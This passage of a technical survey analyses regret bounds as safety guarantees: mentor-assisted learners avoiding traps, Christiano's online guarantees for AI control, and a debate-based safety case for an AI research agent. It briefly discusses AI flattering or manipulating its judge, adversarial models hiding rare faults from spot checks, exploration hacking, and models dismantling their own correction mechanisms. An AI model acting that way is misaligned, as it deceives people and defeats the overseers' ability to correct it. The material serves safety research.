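The other condition covers such rules by combining a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of the two actions. For cutoff rules it is 1, because no such rule operates at the lower of two readings but not at the higher. Inputs are smoothed if the environment chooses only the probability distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution gives no set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under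 a uniform distribution. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the learner has narrowed the cutoff to a range of width 0.001, each input has at most a 1% chance of falling in that range, so the environment can't keep presenting its midpoint.

In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough without smoothing.

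### Worlds with irreversible dynamics

An operator wants the system to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. The process may have traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent.

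They define regret as the difference in expected total reward between the mentor and the agent, each run separately from the same starting state. Like policy regret, this definition evaluates the comparator in the states its own actions would have led to. If the agent enters a trap in the first round and the mentor avoids it, the agent's regret can therefore be nearly $T$.

The proof has three steps, each of which converts a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

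1. Take a learner that needs the correct answer after every round, and let it learn only from a random share of rounds in which it asks.
2. Add the familiarity check, which brings the total regret for avoiding catastrophe down to some $R(T)$ that tends to zero.
3. Use the same algorithm in the Markov decision process. In every round, its probability of being in any group of states differs from the mentor's by at most about $R(T)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret in reward is at most $(T+1)\,R(T)$.

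The last step shows why subconstant regret matters even to someone who cares only about average reward. If $R(T)$ settled at 0.1, the agent could lose a tenth of all the reward.

Both the regret in reward and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again with a logarithmic factor in the regret. For one-dimensional states and a million rounds, this is about 32,000 before constants and logarithms. If the mentor earns 1 per round and an agent in the trap earns nothing, a regret bound of 32,000 limits the chance of entering the trap at the start to about 3%. It would still allow an agent to enter the trap with certainty 32,000 rounds before the end. The second step's guarantee rules this out by limiting the agent's extra chance of being in a trap to about 3% in every round, including the last.

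### What matching the mentor certifies

Both theorems compare the agent with a mentor, who may perform poorly. A mentor with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has a 0.005% chance of avoiding it throughout, so an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial in such cases. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one. The 2025 paper also uses the ratio of the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to the mentor's, which can show a difference even when both chances are small. But an agent that is 99% as likely as this mentor to avoid catastrophe is still almost certain to cause one.

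Any conclusion about the agent's safety therefore also depends on the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe. If that chance is 99.9% over the whole run and the regret bound is 0.01, the agent's chance is at least 98.9%. The mentor's chance is hard to establish, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A mentor that has made 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe could have had only a 5% chance of doing so.

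The theorems also require that the mentor's policy belong to the class the designer specified and that the agent measure similarity accurately. Plaut and colleagues compare measuring similarity accurately to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. In their example, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two as far apart. Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and the 2024 paper shows that no agent that asks only occasionally can avoid all mistakes, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension.

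### Bayesian agents that ask for help

In earlier work, the agent starts with a set of possible worlds and a prior probability for each, then updates the probabilities as it learns. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the set has $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the world and an advisor.

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and adopts a policy that would be optimal if it were true.
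2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.
3. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. The advisor must also choose a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability, but can otherwise be mediocre. The agent's regret is measured against the optimal policy for the true world, so low regret here means near-optimal performance, and the agent can outperform its advisor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent has no such guarantee.

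If the agent plans about $H$ rounds ahead, its total regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are large. The regret bound grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses and all other constants set to 1, the bound is uninformative until $H$ exceeds a trillion.

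The true world must also be among the $N$ hypotheses, or the check can approve a fatal action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make this premise easier to accept by allowing an infinite set, such as all computable worlds. Their agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It asks the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might do sufficiently better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the chance of asking tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result and note that traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general worlds.

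Their safety theorem doesn't use regret. Take any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. For the true world, the prior includes a twin that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can distinguish the two before then, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking the twin seriously and avoids causing the event. If the true world has prior probability $w$ and the twin has $c$ times that, the probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

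$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The designer doesn't have to know which event to fear, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If $c$ and $w$ are both 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid a prior over worlds because these calculations are intractable when the set includes every computable world. Their algorithm still needs a list of candidate mentor policies that includes the true one, and they have to add the assumption about similar inputs.

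### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic design and adds a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, to learn from the mentor.

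Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does almost as well as its best mentor on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This guarantee compares the agent with a mentor that takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap would still satisfy it. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem. If a program of $K$ bits can recognise an event, and $L$ is at least a constant times $2^K$, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor does.

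The other theorem needs a large $L$, but a large $L$ weakens the performance bound, which contains a term of order $L^2\,T^{2/3}$. Even for an event that a 20-bit program could recognise, $L$ has to be about a million or more, and the performance bound then rules nothing out until $T$ exceeds $10^{36}$. The agent might do far better than the bound guarantees, but nobody can run it, because its prior is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without its constraints.

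### Abstaining when there is no mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it acts, the reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial for one familiar input and that the reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that input. If the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very far away, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent cannot safely find out whether acting is beneficial.

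Their algorithm abstains at any distance beyond $\ln T$. Closer in, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. Its expected regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but the bound becomes useful only after many rounds. With one-dimensional inputs and all constants set to 1, the bound still allows regret of about 1.9 per round after a million rounds, while an agent that always abstained would have regret of at most 1 per round.

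Sublinear regret also gives weaker protection here than subconstant regret does in the work with mentors. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single action within the permitted distance can lose about 14 in a run of a million rounds, and more in a longer run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds, because any finite loss becomes negligible in a long enough run. They suggest using inescapable traps to model errors that stay catastrophic in a run of any length.

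## Christiano's use of online guarantees to reason about advanced AI

The theorems about irreversible actions apply to algorithms that a designer has written out in full. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, wanted to reason about systems that nobody yet knew how to build. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post on his AI control blog, he looks for arguments that an AI that does one thing well, such as predicting, would let people build an AI that does something else well. Such an argument needs a definition of predicting well that does not refer to how the system works inside, and Christiano borrows one from online learning.

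### Matching the best human strategy

The definition starts with a comparator class, such as every prediction strategy a living human could carry out. A system predicts well if, on any sequence of data, its total performance comes close to that of the best fixed strategy in the class. Christiano calls a system that meets this standard superhuman, though the standard only requires it to match the best person.

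Christiano contrasts the online guarantee with a batch guarantee, under which a system trained on enough examples does nearly as well as the best comparator on a new example from the same source. He considers the batch guarantee almost impossible to use rigorously in a realistic setting, because the data a system receives after training normally come from a different distribution. The online guarantee requires no assumptions about the source, and he thinks it is almost as easy to achieve. He admits that it is crude and describes an algorithm's actual performance poorly.

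Competing with all human strategies is conceivable only because, as Christiano notes, prediction allows full feedback, so regret need only grow logarithmically with the number of strategies. Suppose each strategy fits in a million bits, which allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strategies. A learner that starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule has a total regret of at most about 693,000 under logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for probability forecasts, or 0.0007 per prediction over a billion predictions. A learner that could score only the strategy it had just used might have to try them all, and its regret would be roughly proportional to their number. The calculation shows only what is mathematically possible, since no computer could run either learner.

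The choice of class also determines how the system must use unlabelled data. A person who had to sort images after seeing a few thousand labelled ones would also learn from the billions of unlabelled ones. A system that matches human strategies must therefore learn from unlabelled images too, although it still needs some labels.

### Good marks on trivia

Christiano himself objects that, under this definition, the total can look good while every important prediction is wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no predictions. Of these, 9,000 concern trivial details that look almost random to people, and somebody will act on the other 1,000. The table shows the number of mistakes.

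| | 9,000 trivial items | 1,000 important items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human strategy | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| System | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Human who can consult the system | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The system's regret against the best human strategy is 1,900 − 4,500 = −2,600, so it easily satisfies the guarantee. It makes 3,600 fewer mistakes on trivia, so it could get 3,600 important predictions wrong before its regret turned positive. Christiano describes this as earning a point for each trivial detail and spending a point on each wrong answer that matters. He thinks this would be very unnatural behaviour for a predictor, but human-level overall performance does not rule it out.

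Counting each important mistake more than 3.6 times as heavily as a trivial one would make the system's regret positive. But someone has to know in advance which predictions matter, and regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. If one mistake among the 10,000 would be a million times as bad as any other, Hedge's bound for ten comparators rises from 0.030 to 30,000 per prediction. That bound guarantees nothing, because the average loss cannot exceed about 101. In a later discussion, Christiano said he wanted to deal with catastrophic failures separately, partly to keep such weights from growing too large.

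### Comparators built from the system itself

Christiano's solution is to compare the system with modified versions of itself. The comparison class, C[Predict], could contain every strategy that a person could carry out while consulting the system. In the strategy in the last row of the table, the person uses the system for trivia and human judgement for everything else. The system's regret against that strategy is 1,000, or 0.1 per prediction, so a system with vanishing regret against this class could not keep failing in this way.

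Swap regret also compares a learner with altered versions of its own behaviour, but it would not reveal the problem if the only options were "yes" and "no". Suppose 19% of the system's yes answers and 19% of its no answers are wrong. Changing every yes to a no, or every no to a yes, would add errors, so swap regret is zero. The person in C[Predict] does better by looking at the question as well as the answer.

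A learner that competes with modified versions of itself faces a circular problem, because every improvement it makes also changes the versions it is compared with. Blum and Mansour's algorithm for swap regret handles this by using a stationary distribution. *Online Learning 1*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, takes a similar approach to prediction. It uses a fixed point of the experts to get low regret even when their predictions are not fixed in advance.

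Christiano calls the repair "unsatisfying" without giving reasons, but it has some weaknesses. There is no definition of a simple modification, and adding more modifications loosens the provable bound. The comparator class also depends on what the person can recognise. Suppose the person can identify only 600 of the important questions. A system that fails on the other 400, and errs on trivia as before, makes 1,300 mistakes. A person who relies on it for those 400 also makes 1,300 mistakes, so the system has no regret. The approximation gap remains, even though the comparators now include the system's own abilities.

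### Answers that change how people score them

Christiano distinguishes two online guarantees for a system whose answers can influence the person scoring them. One evaluates alternative answers under a fixed scoring rule, while the other lets the scoring rule depend on the answer.

Suppose a user would score an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, but being flattered changes the user's judgement so that the honest answer would score 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If regret is calculated with the scoring rule held fixed, neither choice has any regret, because each scores higher than the alternative under the rule that results from choosing it. If the calculation includes the answer's effect on the rule, honesty has a regret of 0.3 a round (0.9 minus 0.6), and a no-regret system has to flatter.

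The distinction resembles the one between ordinary regret and policy regret, except that the reaction comes within the same round. Against tit-for-tat, ignoring the opponent's reaction led the learner to defect. For AI control, Christiano expects the guarantee with a fixed scoring rule to be more useful and easier to obtain. The example suggests why, since that guarantee does not reward a system for manipulating its judge, though it doesn't penalise manipulation either.

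### Scarce human feedback

Both guarantees need someone to score the answers. Christiano is sceptical of plans to train a system on questions with known answers and then rely on it for questions that nobody can check. Many models could fit the training answers, including one that predicts what the trainer would say rather than what is true. If a truthful model would give the same answers to every available question, regret on the training questions can't distinguish the two.

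People also don't have time to check everything they are able to check. *Handling adversarial errors*, a companion post, argues that some features of a domain will almost always be missing from the training data, so nobody can realistically declare a model fully trained. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* illustrates the problem with a system that answers 100,000 questions a day. A person has time to answer one of them for comparison, and the day goes badly if any of the system's answers is unacceptable.

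If a faulty model gets one of its 100,000 questions wrong every day and a person checks one question at random each day, finding the fault will take 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years. The model's average error rate is only 0.00001, but it makes an error every day. *Active learning for opaque predictors* explains how faults could be this rare. A predictor might give equal probability to the intended model and to an adversarial one that differs from it only in a few strategically chosen situations. Checking one of those situations would eliminate the adversarial model, but whether the predictor can help people find them is an open question.

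### The scheme under discussion in 2018

Christiano returned to online guarantees in the comments under *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu published in July 2018. The FAQ explains Christiano's plan for building powerful assistants in small steps. Many copies of an agent, A, form an amplified agent by working together on a task that is too hard for one copy. Designers then train a new agent that takes less compute to run and is stronger than A but weaker than the amplified agent, and they repeat the process. The amplified agent thoroughly examines a random sample of the new agent's work.

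In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, produces functions that fail in odd ways on inputs that look typical. Christiano replied that the evidence so far was consistent with such networks achieving an online regret bound in practice, if training continues on the inputs the system actually receives. This is a hypothesis about how networks behave, and as with GPT-4's measured regret, good results on some sequences do not prove it for all of them.

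Another commenter asked how the scheme fitted the bound for bandit feedback, which grows with the square root of the number of options. If each option is a hypothesis about how to behave, that number is exponentially large. Christiano answered that the number of hypotheses matters only through its logarithm, while a separate factor measures how hard it is to find good actions by trial and error. Ignoring constants, with $2^{1{,}000}$ hypotheses and ten possible actions, average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 693,000 rounds. Christiano added that demonstrations from the amplified agent could reduce the need for trial and error, and that experiments would show whether learning was fast enough. The commenter had assumed that the scheme needed a proved bound, but accepted the explanation for the time being.

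### Whether a regret bound protects against distributional shift

A distributional shift is a change in the kind of input a system receives. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that such shifts are inevitable in general settings and cause many safety failures. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists them among the reasons a model that does well in training may act unsafely elsewhere.

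The commenter suggested that a good online guarantee would make a system immune to shifts, because it assumes nothing about the data. Christiano disagreed, because the guarantee concerns average performance over a long sequence on which the system keeps learning. A system that trains for a while and is then deployed could do arbitrarily badly until it receives corrective data, and data that arrive after a catastrophe are generally too late to help.

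The commenter then made the argument more precise. Suppose total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt T$ and one comparator never errs. After a million rounds the bound is 2,000, and over the next 1,000 rounds it rises by only about 1. A system that has already made 2,000 mistakes can therefore make only about one more in those rounds, whatever the data. A system that has made 1,000 mistakes could get all of the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound.

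Christiano agreed with the mathematics but called it "extremely infeasible" to use up the whole allowance in training. Developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make.

Even a system with no allowance left is less safe than the commenter's argument implies, because its further mistakes are limited only relative to the comparator. Suppose filter A makes no mistakes in a million rounds and filter B makes 500,000. The data then change so that A is always wrong and B is always right. Hedge weights filters by their total mistakes, so it would stay with A and be wrong for nearly 500,000 more rounds without breaking its regret bound. The bound protects against a shift only if a single comparator does well both before and after it.

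### Tasks that are "not too hard"

The commenter asked whether the class must contain a hypothesis that does well on all possible inputs. Christiano did not expect any model to achieve that, and required only good average performance on the tasks that actually arise.

1. If the amplification procedure works, the amplified agent can do a task that is "not too hard" as long as A can do subtasks that are also not too hard.
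2. For those subtasks, A has a regret bound against some model that does them well on average.
3. Training A on the subtasks that arise eventually makes it do them well on average too, so the amplified agent succeeds at the original task on average.
4. This remains true when the tasks change, provided that a single model does well over the whole sequence.

The commenter then asked whether one must also show how well the class performs when judged by the ground truth, since regret only measures performance relative to the best member of the class. Christiano said yes, and that this is what "not too hard" means. He therefore conceded that the regret bound needs a separate premise about absolute performance, but the commenter's stronger demand for success on every possible input was unnecessary.

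Christiano proposed two ways to support the premise. Developers can test in advance whether a model is good at concrete tasks that do not get harder as models improve. For other tasks, they can assume that machine learning will be able to do something with a large effect on the world, and argue that the safety subtasks are not much harder than that. The second approach fits Christiano's aim of competing with unsafe AI rather than guaranteeing good performance from any system. But regret theory cannot show that the safety subtasks are not much harder. Finding a rare flaw in a powerful model, for example, could be much harder than building the model.

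### Averages over many trials

The main task Christiano had in mind was testing whether a new model would ever behave catastrophically. He argued that average performance is enough for this, because the amplified agent can run the test repeatedly. If the agent fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests miss a flaw, which is very different from the model causing a catastrophe on 10% of inputs.

The commenter objected that a tester could do well on average over many models and still fail on the one that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the tester's work would be examining the current model, so persistent failure there would show up in the average. The commenter then pointed out that if regret is 1,000 below the bound, the next 1,000 tests could all fail without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this and said that 1,001 tests would then be needed, which would probably still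 be a tiny share of the total cost of training.

This is a good answer if the comparator always succeeds and one success is enough. A tester that finds an input on which the model misbehaves gives people evidence they can act on, even if its first 1,000 attempts failed. The answer does not carry over to a deployed system, where one failure could cause a disaster. Christiano made the same distinction in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he described the harder problem as a model that responds to a shift by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. His later low-stakes argument excludes such cases.

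Another objection in the thread was that the value of a system's work may not be an average over its decisions. For example, one wrong character can make a whole program crash. In Christiano's approach, the overseer who scores the system's work must account for such effects, so part of the safety argument depends on the scores rather than on the learner.

### Regret that comes due after deployment

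The commenter's last question was about agents that need human feedback. If a system incurs much less regret in training than the bound allows, it could incur the rest at any time after deployment. It would then need more human judgements to recover, and people may be far too slow to supply them. If so, its operators would have to let competitors get ahead or keep running the system without enough oversight.

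Christiano answered "Yes" and added that the problem affects every machine-learning system, though an unaligned system can get its new training data directly from the world instead of waiting for people.

Christiano notes that when people evaluate a random fraction $x$ of decisions, the bound on total regret is $1/x$ times as large as the bound for the evaluated decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and people evaluate 100 a day, or one in 864,000. If the regret bound still allows 1,000 mistakes on evaluated decisions, that corresponds to 864 million mistakes in total, or ten days in which every decision is wrong.

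Christiano hoped to avoid this either by breaking the questions put to people into pieces so simple that the lowest-level agents could learn to answer them under any distribution, or by removing the need for people altogether. He said that if neither worked, it was unclear whether anything could be done formally, although he still expected things to turn out well. He put the chance that one of the two would work at more than 50%, assuming the scheme worked at all.

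## A safety case for an AI research agent that rests on a regret bound

A guarantee about averages is much more useful when no single decision can do serious damage. In 2021 Christiano proposed studying alignment under this condition as a separate problem, which he called low-stakes alignment. He argued that in this setting, a system that keeps learning needs little more than a good training objective. The UK AI Security Institute later built on this idea to outline how a company might argue that its automated researcher is safe.

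### The cost of a decision and the delay before retraining

Suppose an AI system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility of the whole run if the system's decision in round $t$ is $y$ and an aligned system, meaning one that does what its operators want, makes every decision after that. Two quantities describe the stakes:

- $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, which is the largest possible difference between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$ for any two decisions.
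- $k$ is the latency, the number of rounds that pass before developers can retrain the system on the results of a decision.

Christiano aims for a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt T)$ of what an aligned system would have achieved, where the $O$ notation omits a constant factor.

To derive this, start from an imaginary run in which the aligned system makes every decision, and replace its decisions with the real ones, one at a time from the first. If the real decision in round $t$ is $y_t$ and the aligned system would have chosen $y_t^*$ in the same position, that replacement lowers the utility by $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$. After $T$ replacements the imaginary run has become the real one, so the total shortfall is exactly

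$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

No term exceeds $\rho$, and the sum has the form of a regret against the aligned system. If the loss is convex and retraining is immediate, gradient descent keeps the sum to order $\rho\sqrt T$. Christiano works through only that case and expects longer delays to give basically the same result, with an extra factor of $k$.

The definition of $U_t$ also covers environments that react to the agent. Against tit-for-tat, for example, $U_t$ includes the loss from the opponent's retaliation when the learner defects. If the aligned policy is always to cooperate, the sum of $U_t$ over 10,000 rounds for a learner that always defects is its policy regret of 9,998, rather than its ordinary regret, which is zero.

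If $U_t$ includes later effects, one bad decision can cause a very large loss. If a single action can forfeit the rest of the run, $\rho$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound rules nothing out. "Low stakes" means that $\rho k$, the damage a system can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano does not think a low-stakes world would be safe by default. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things can still deteriorate through thousands of small steps.

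### Where the proof stops short of neural networks

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and Christiano says he can't easily prove a regret bound for neural networks. He still expects something similar to hold. Gradient descent may fail to find the best possible network, but this limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the sensible comparator is the best model that training can find. He considers the argument for a regret bound against that comparator to be heuristic but sound, and broadly consistent with the experiments he knew of.

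This moves the difficulty into the comparator. The bound is useful only if training could find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one, and Christiano answers that any satisfactory alignment method has to show this anyway. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means the regret bound is not evidence that training can find an aligned model. If the best model training can find is misaligned, a system can have no regret by matching it.

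The derivation also assumes that developers can compute $U_t$ exactly, which they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore settles for doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation rather than on every possible sequence. This is a large concession, because regret bounds, unlike most guarantees in statistics, hold on every sequence.

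A smaller gap is that the aligned model in the derivation grows more capable along with the system, while standard regret bounds use a fixed comparator. Christiano suggests comparing the system with the best modified version of itself, or with the most capable aligned model available at the end of training, which he expects to be somewhat harder.

### An agent trained by debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. Developers then reset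 the data centre. A second copy of the system, which advises staff and cannot run code, would need its own, similar safety case.

People can't reliably judge such work unaided, so the agent learns through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge decides the rewards. Here the judge is a model that imitates human judges. Debate continues after deployment to evaluate every action the agent takes, and developers retrain the agent on the results every $k$ steps.

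The safety case makes four key claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by adopting any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a small share $e$ of cases.
3. Retraining keeps the error rate from drifting past a set limit during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

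The regret bound for deployment supports claim 3. Claims 1 and 2 must establish how good the agent is to begin with, and claim 4 must establish that $\rho$ is small.

### Reaching the equilibrium

The theorem behind the poker programs is not enough to establish claim 1. Debate is a zero-sum game, so if both debaters had low regret against every possible strategy, their average play would be close to an equilibrium. But a debater in training learns only from the arguments it has tried. Two rock-paper-scissors players who never try paper will settle on rock, and debaters who never try some winning line of argument can similarly settle on a weaker one.

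Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. They list several ideas for obtaining this evidence but admit that nobody yet knows how to do it. Exploration may fall short by chance, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that a sufficiently capable model could also limit it on purpose. The remaining evidence for claim 1 is weak. Rewards that level off suggest that training has reached a local equilibrium, which may not be the global one. An efficient algorithm can find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that.

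A critic in the online discussion of the sketch objected that a full exploration guarantee would be almost as hard to obtain as alignment, because it would mean making an AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify. The critic also expected further training to keep improving the debaters, so developers would not know when they had trained them enough. Both points count against a guarantee meant to cover AI systems of every capability level. But the sketch assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman, and the critic thought partial solutions for particular capability levels were feasible.

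### Correct answers at the equilibrium

Claim 2 depends on the rules of the debate. In the original version, one debater divides an argument into parts and the other has to point to a false one. This fails if both know a flaw exists but neither can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors, even when finding them would take too long. A debater who claims that the number has no factors can divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim that each interval contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which.

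The sketch relies on a newer protocol, set out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the question itself, and the prover predicted the direction of the difference, the prover earns a reward that grows with its size.
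4. The prover picks one subclaim and the debate continues with that, until human judgement can settle what is left.

Suppose the prover offers 100 intervals and one of them contains a factor. The estimator can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. A prover that can't tell which claim is false will almost certainly pick a true one. The estimator's probability for that claim is off by only 0.01, so the prover earns very little.

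To prove that this works in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by running online gradient descent on losses that measure how well the prover can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. The convergence bound limits both what a dishonest prover can gain and how much computation the estimator needs. This bound is a theorem because the problem is convex, unlike the bound for a deployed neural network, which is not a theorem.

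An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is $s$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\delta$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $s\delta$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable ones, so the argument is 4-stable. Many correct arguments are less stable than this, and the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this makes the protocol less useful, because rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting a false one.

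The theorem states that the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ in every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to its strategy first. For an error rate of 1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.002. With 4-stable arguments and five levels of recursion, the debaters must then be within $0.002/4^6$ of equilibrium, about half a millionth, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to 1. The prover must also know the answers, and have stable arguments for them, on all but half a millionth of the questions. The size of the estimator in the proof grows with the inverse square of the same number, a factor of about four trillion. Training might reach a good equilibrium without meeting these conditions, but the theorem would not then justify believing that it had.

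An earlier preprint also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The paper's last three authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probabilities of individual subclaims instead. A developer who had cited the preprint in a safety case would have had to reopen claim 2.

Even a perfect debate can only match what the judges would have concluded with unlimited time. Buhl and colleagues compare it with a procedure, far too long to run in practice, that explores every argument and counter-argument and consults a judge about each. The safety case must then include an argument that this procedure finds the truth. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but systematic ones remain and become part of $e$. In the discussion under the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a reader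 worried that debates would present judges with questions so unfamiliar that their judgement would break down. The respondent conceded that the method would not be competitive if this happened too often.

### Retraining during deployment

The debate theorem averages over questions from one fixed distribution. A deployed agent will get different questions, and it may behave differently once training ends. Buhl and colleagues therefore continue training throughout deployment, so that the agent's incentives stay the same, and apply Christiano's regret bound to this continued training.

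The bound is weaker than claim 3 because it limits the total loss over $T$ decisions, not the error rate during any particular stretch. With $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and a million decisions, it permits a total loss of 100,000, ignoring constants. The agent could incur all of that loss by making 100,000 consecutive wrong decisions after its tasks change. Good work on trivial decisions could also offset bad work on important ones, an objection Christiano himself makes to average guarantees. To show that the error rate stays below a limit at all times, developers would have to measure how quickly this model recovers when its tasks change.

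The same weakness affects Claim 4. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could, then argue that an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions between two resets. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run between resets, an average of 1% are bad, and serious harm requires 50 bad actions in one run. The agent then averages ten bad actions per run, and if they were independent, the chance of reaching 50 would be negligible. Without independence, the average implies only that the chance is at most 20%, since one run in five could contain 50 bad actions and the other four none.

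Repeated checks have the same problem. In the sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper $n$ times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each of three debates independently missed a false claim 10% of the time, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But if the first debate missed it because the judges share a bias, the other two would probably miss it too.

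### The error that never averages out

Buhl and colleagues state their four claims in yes-or-no form for simplicity. They also suggest a continuous version, in which the agent's total shortfall from an aligned system is at most

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt T + \rho e T\big).$$

The first term is Christiano's bound. The second is the loss from errors that remain after training, at up to $\rho$ each. The table uses $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and $e=0.01$ and omits constants.

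| Decisions ($T$) | $\rho k\sqrt T$ | $\rho eT$ | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 0.011 |

After 10,000 decisions the bound rules nothing out, because the loss from each decision is at most 1. The two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, which a system making 1,000 decisions a second would reach in 28 hours. After that the linear term is larger, and the bound per decision never falls below 0.01.

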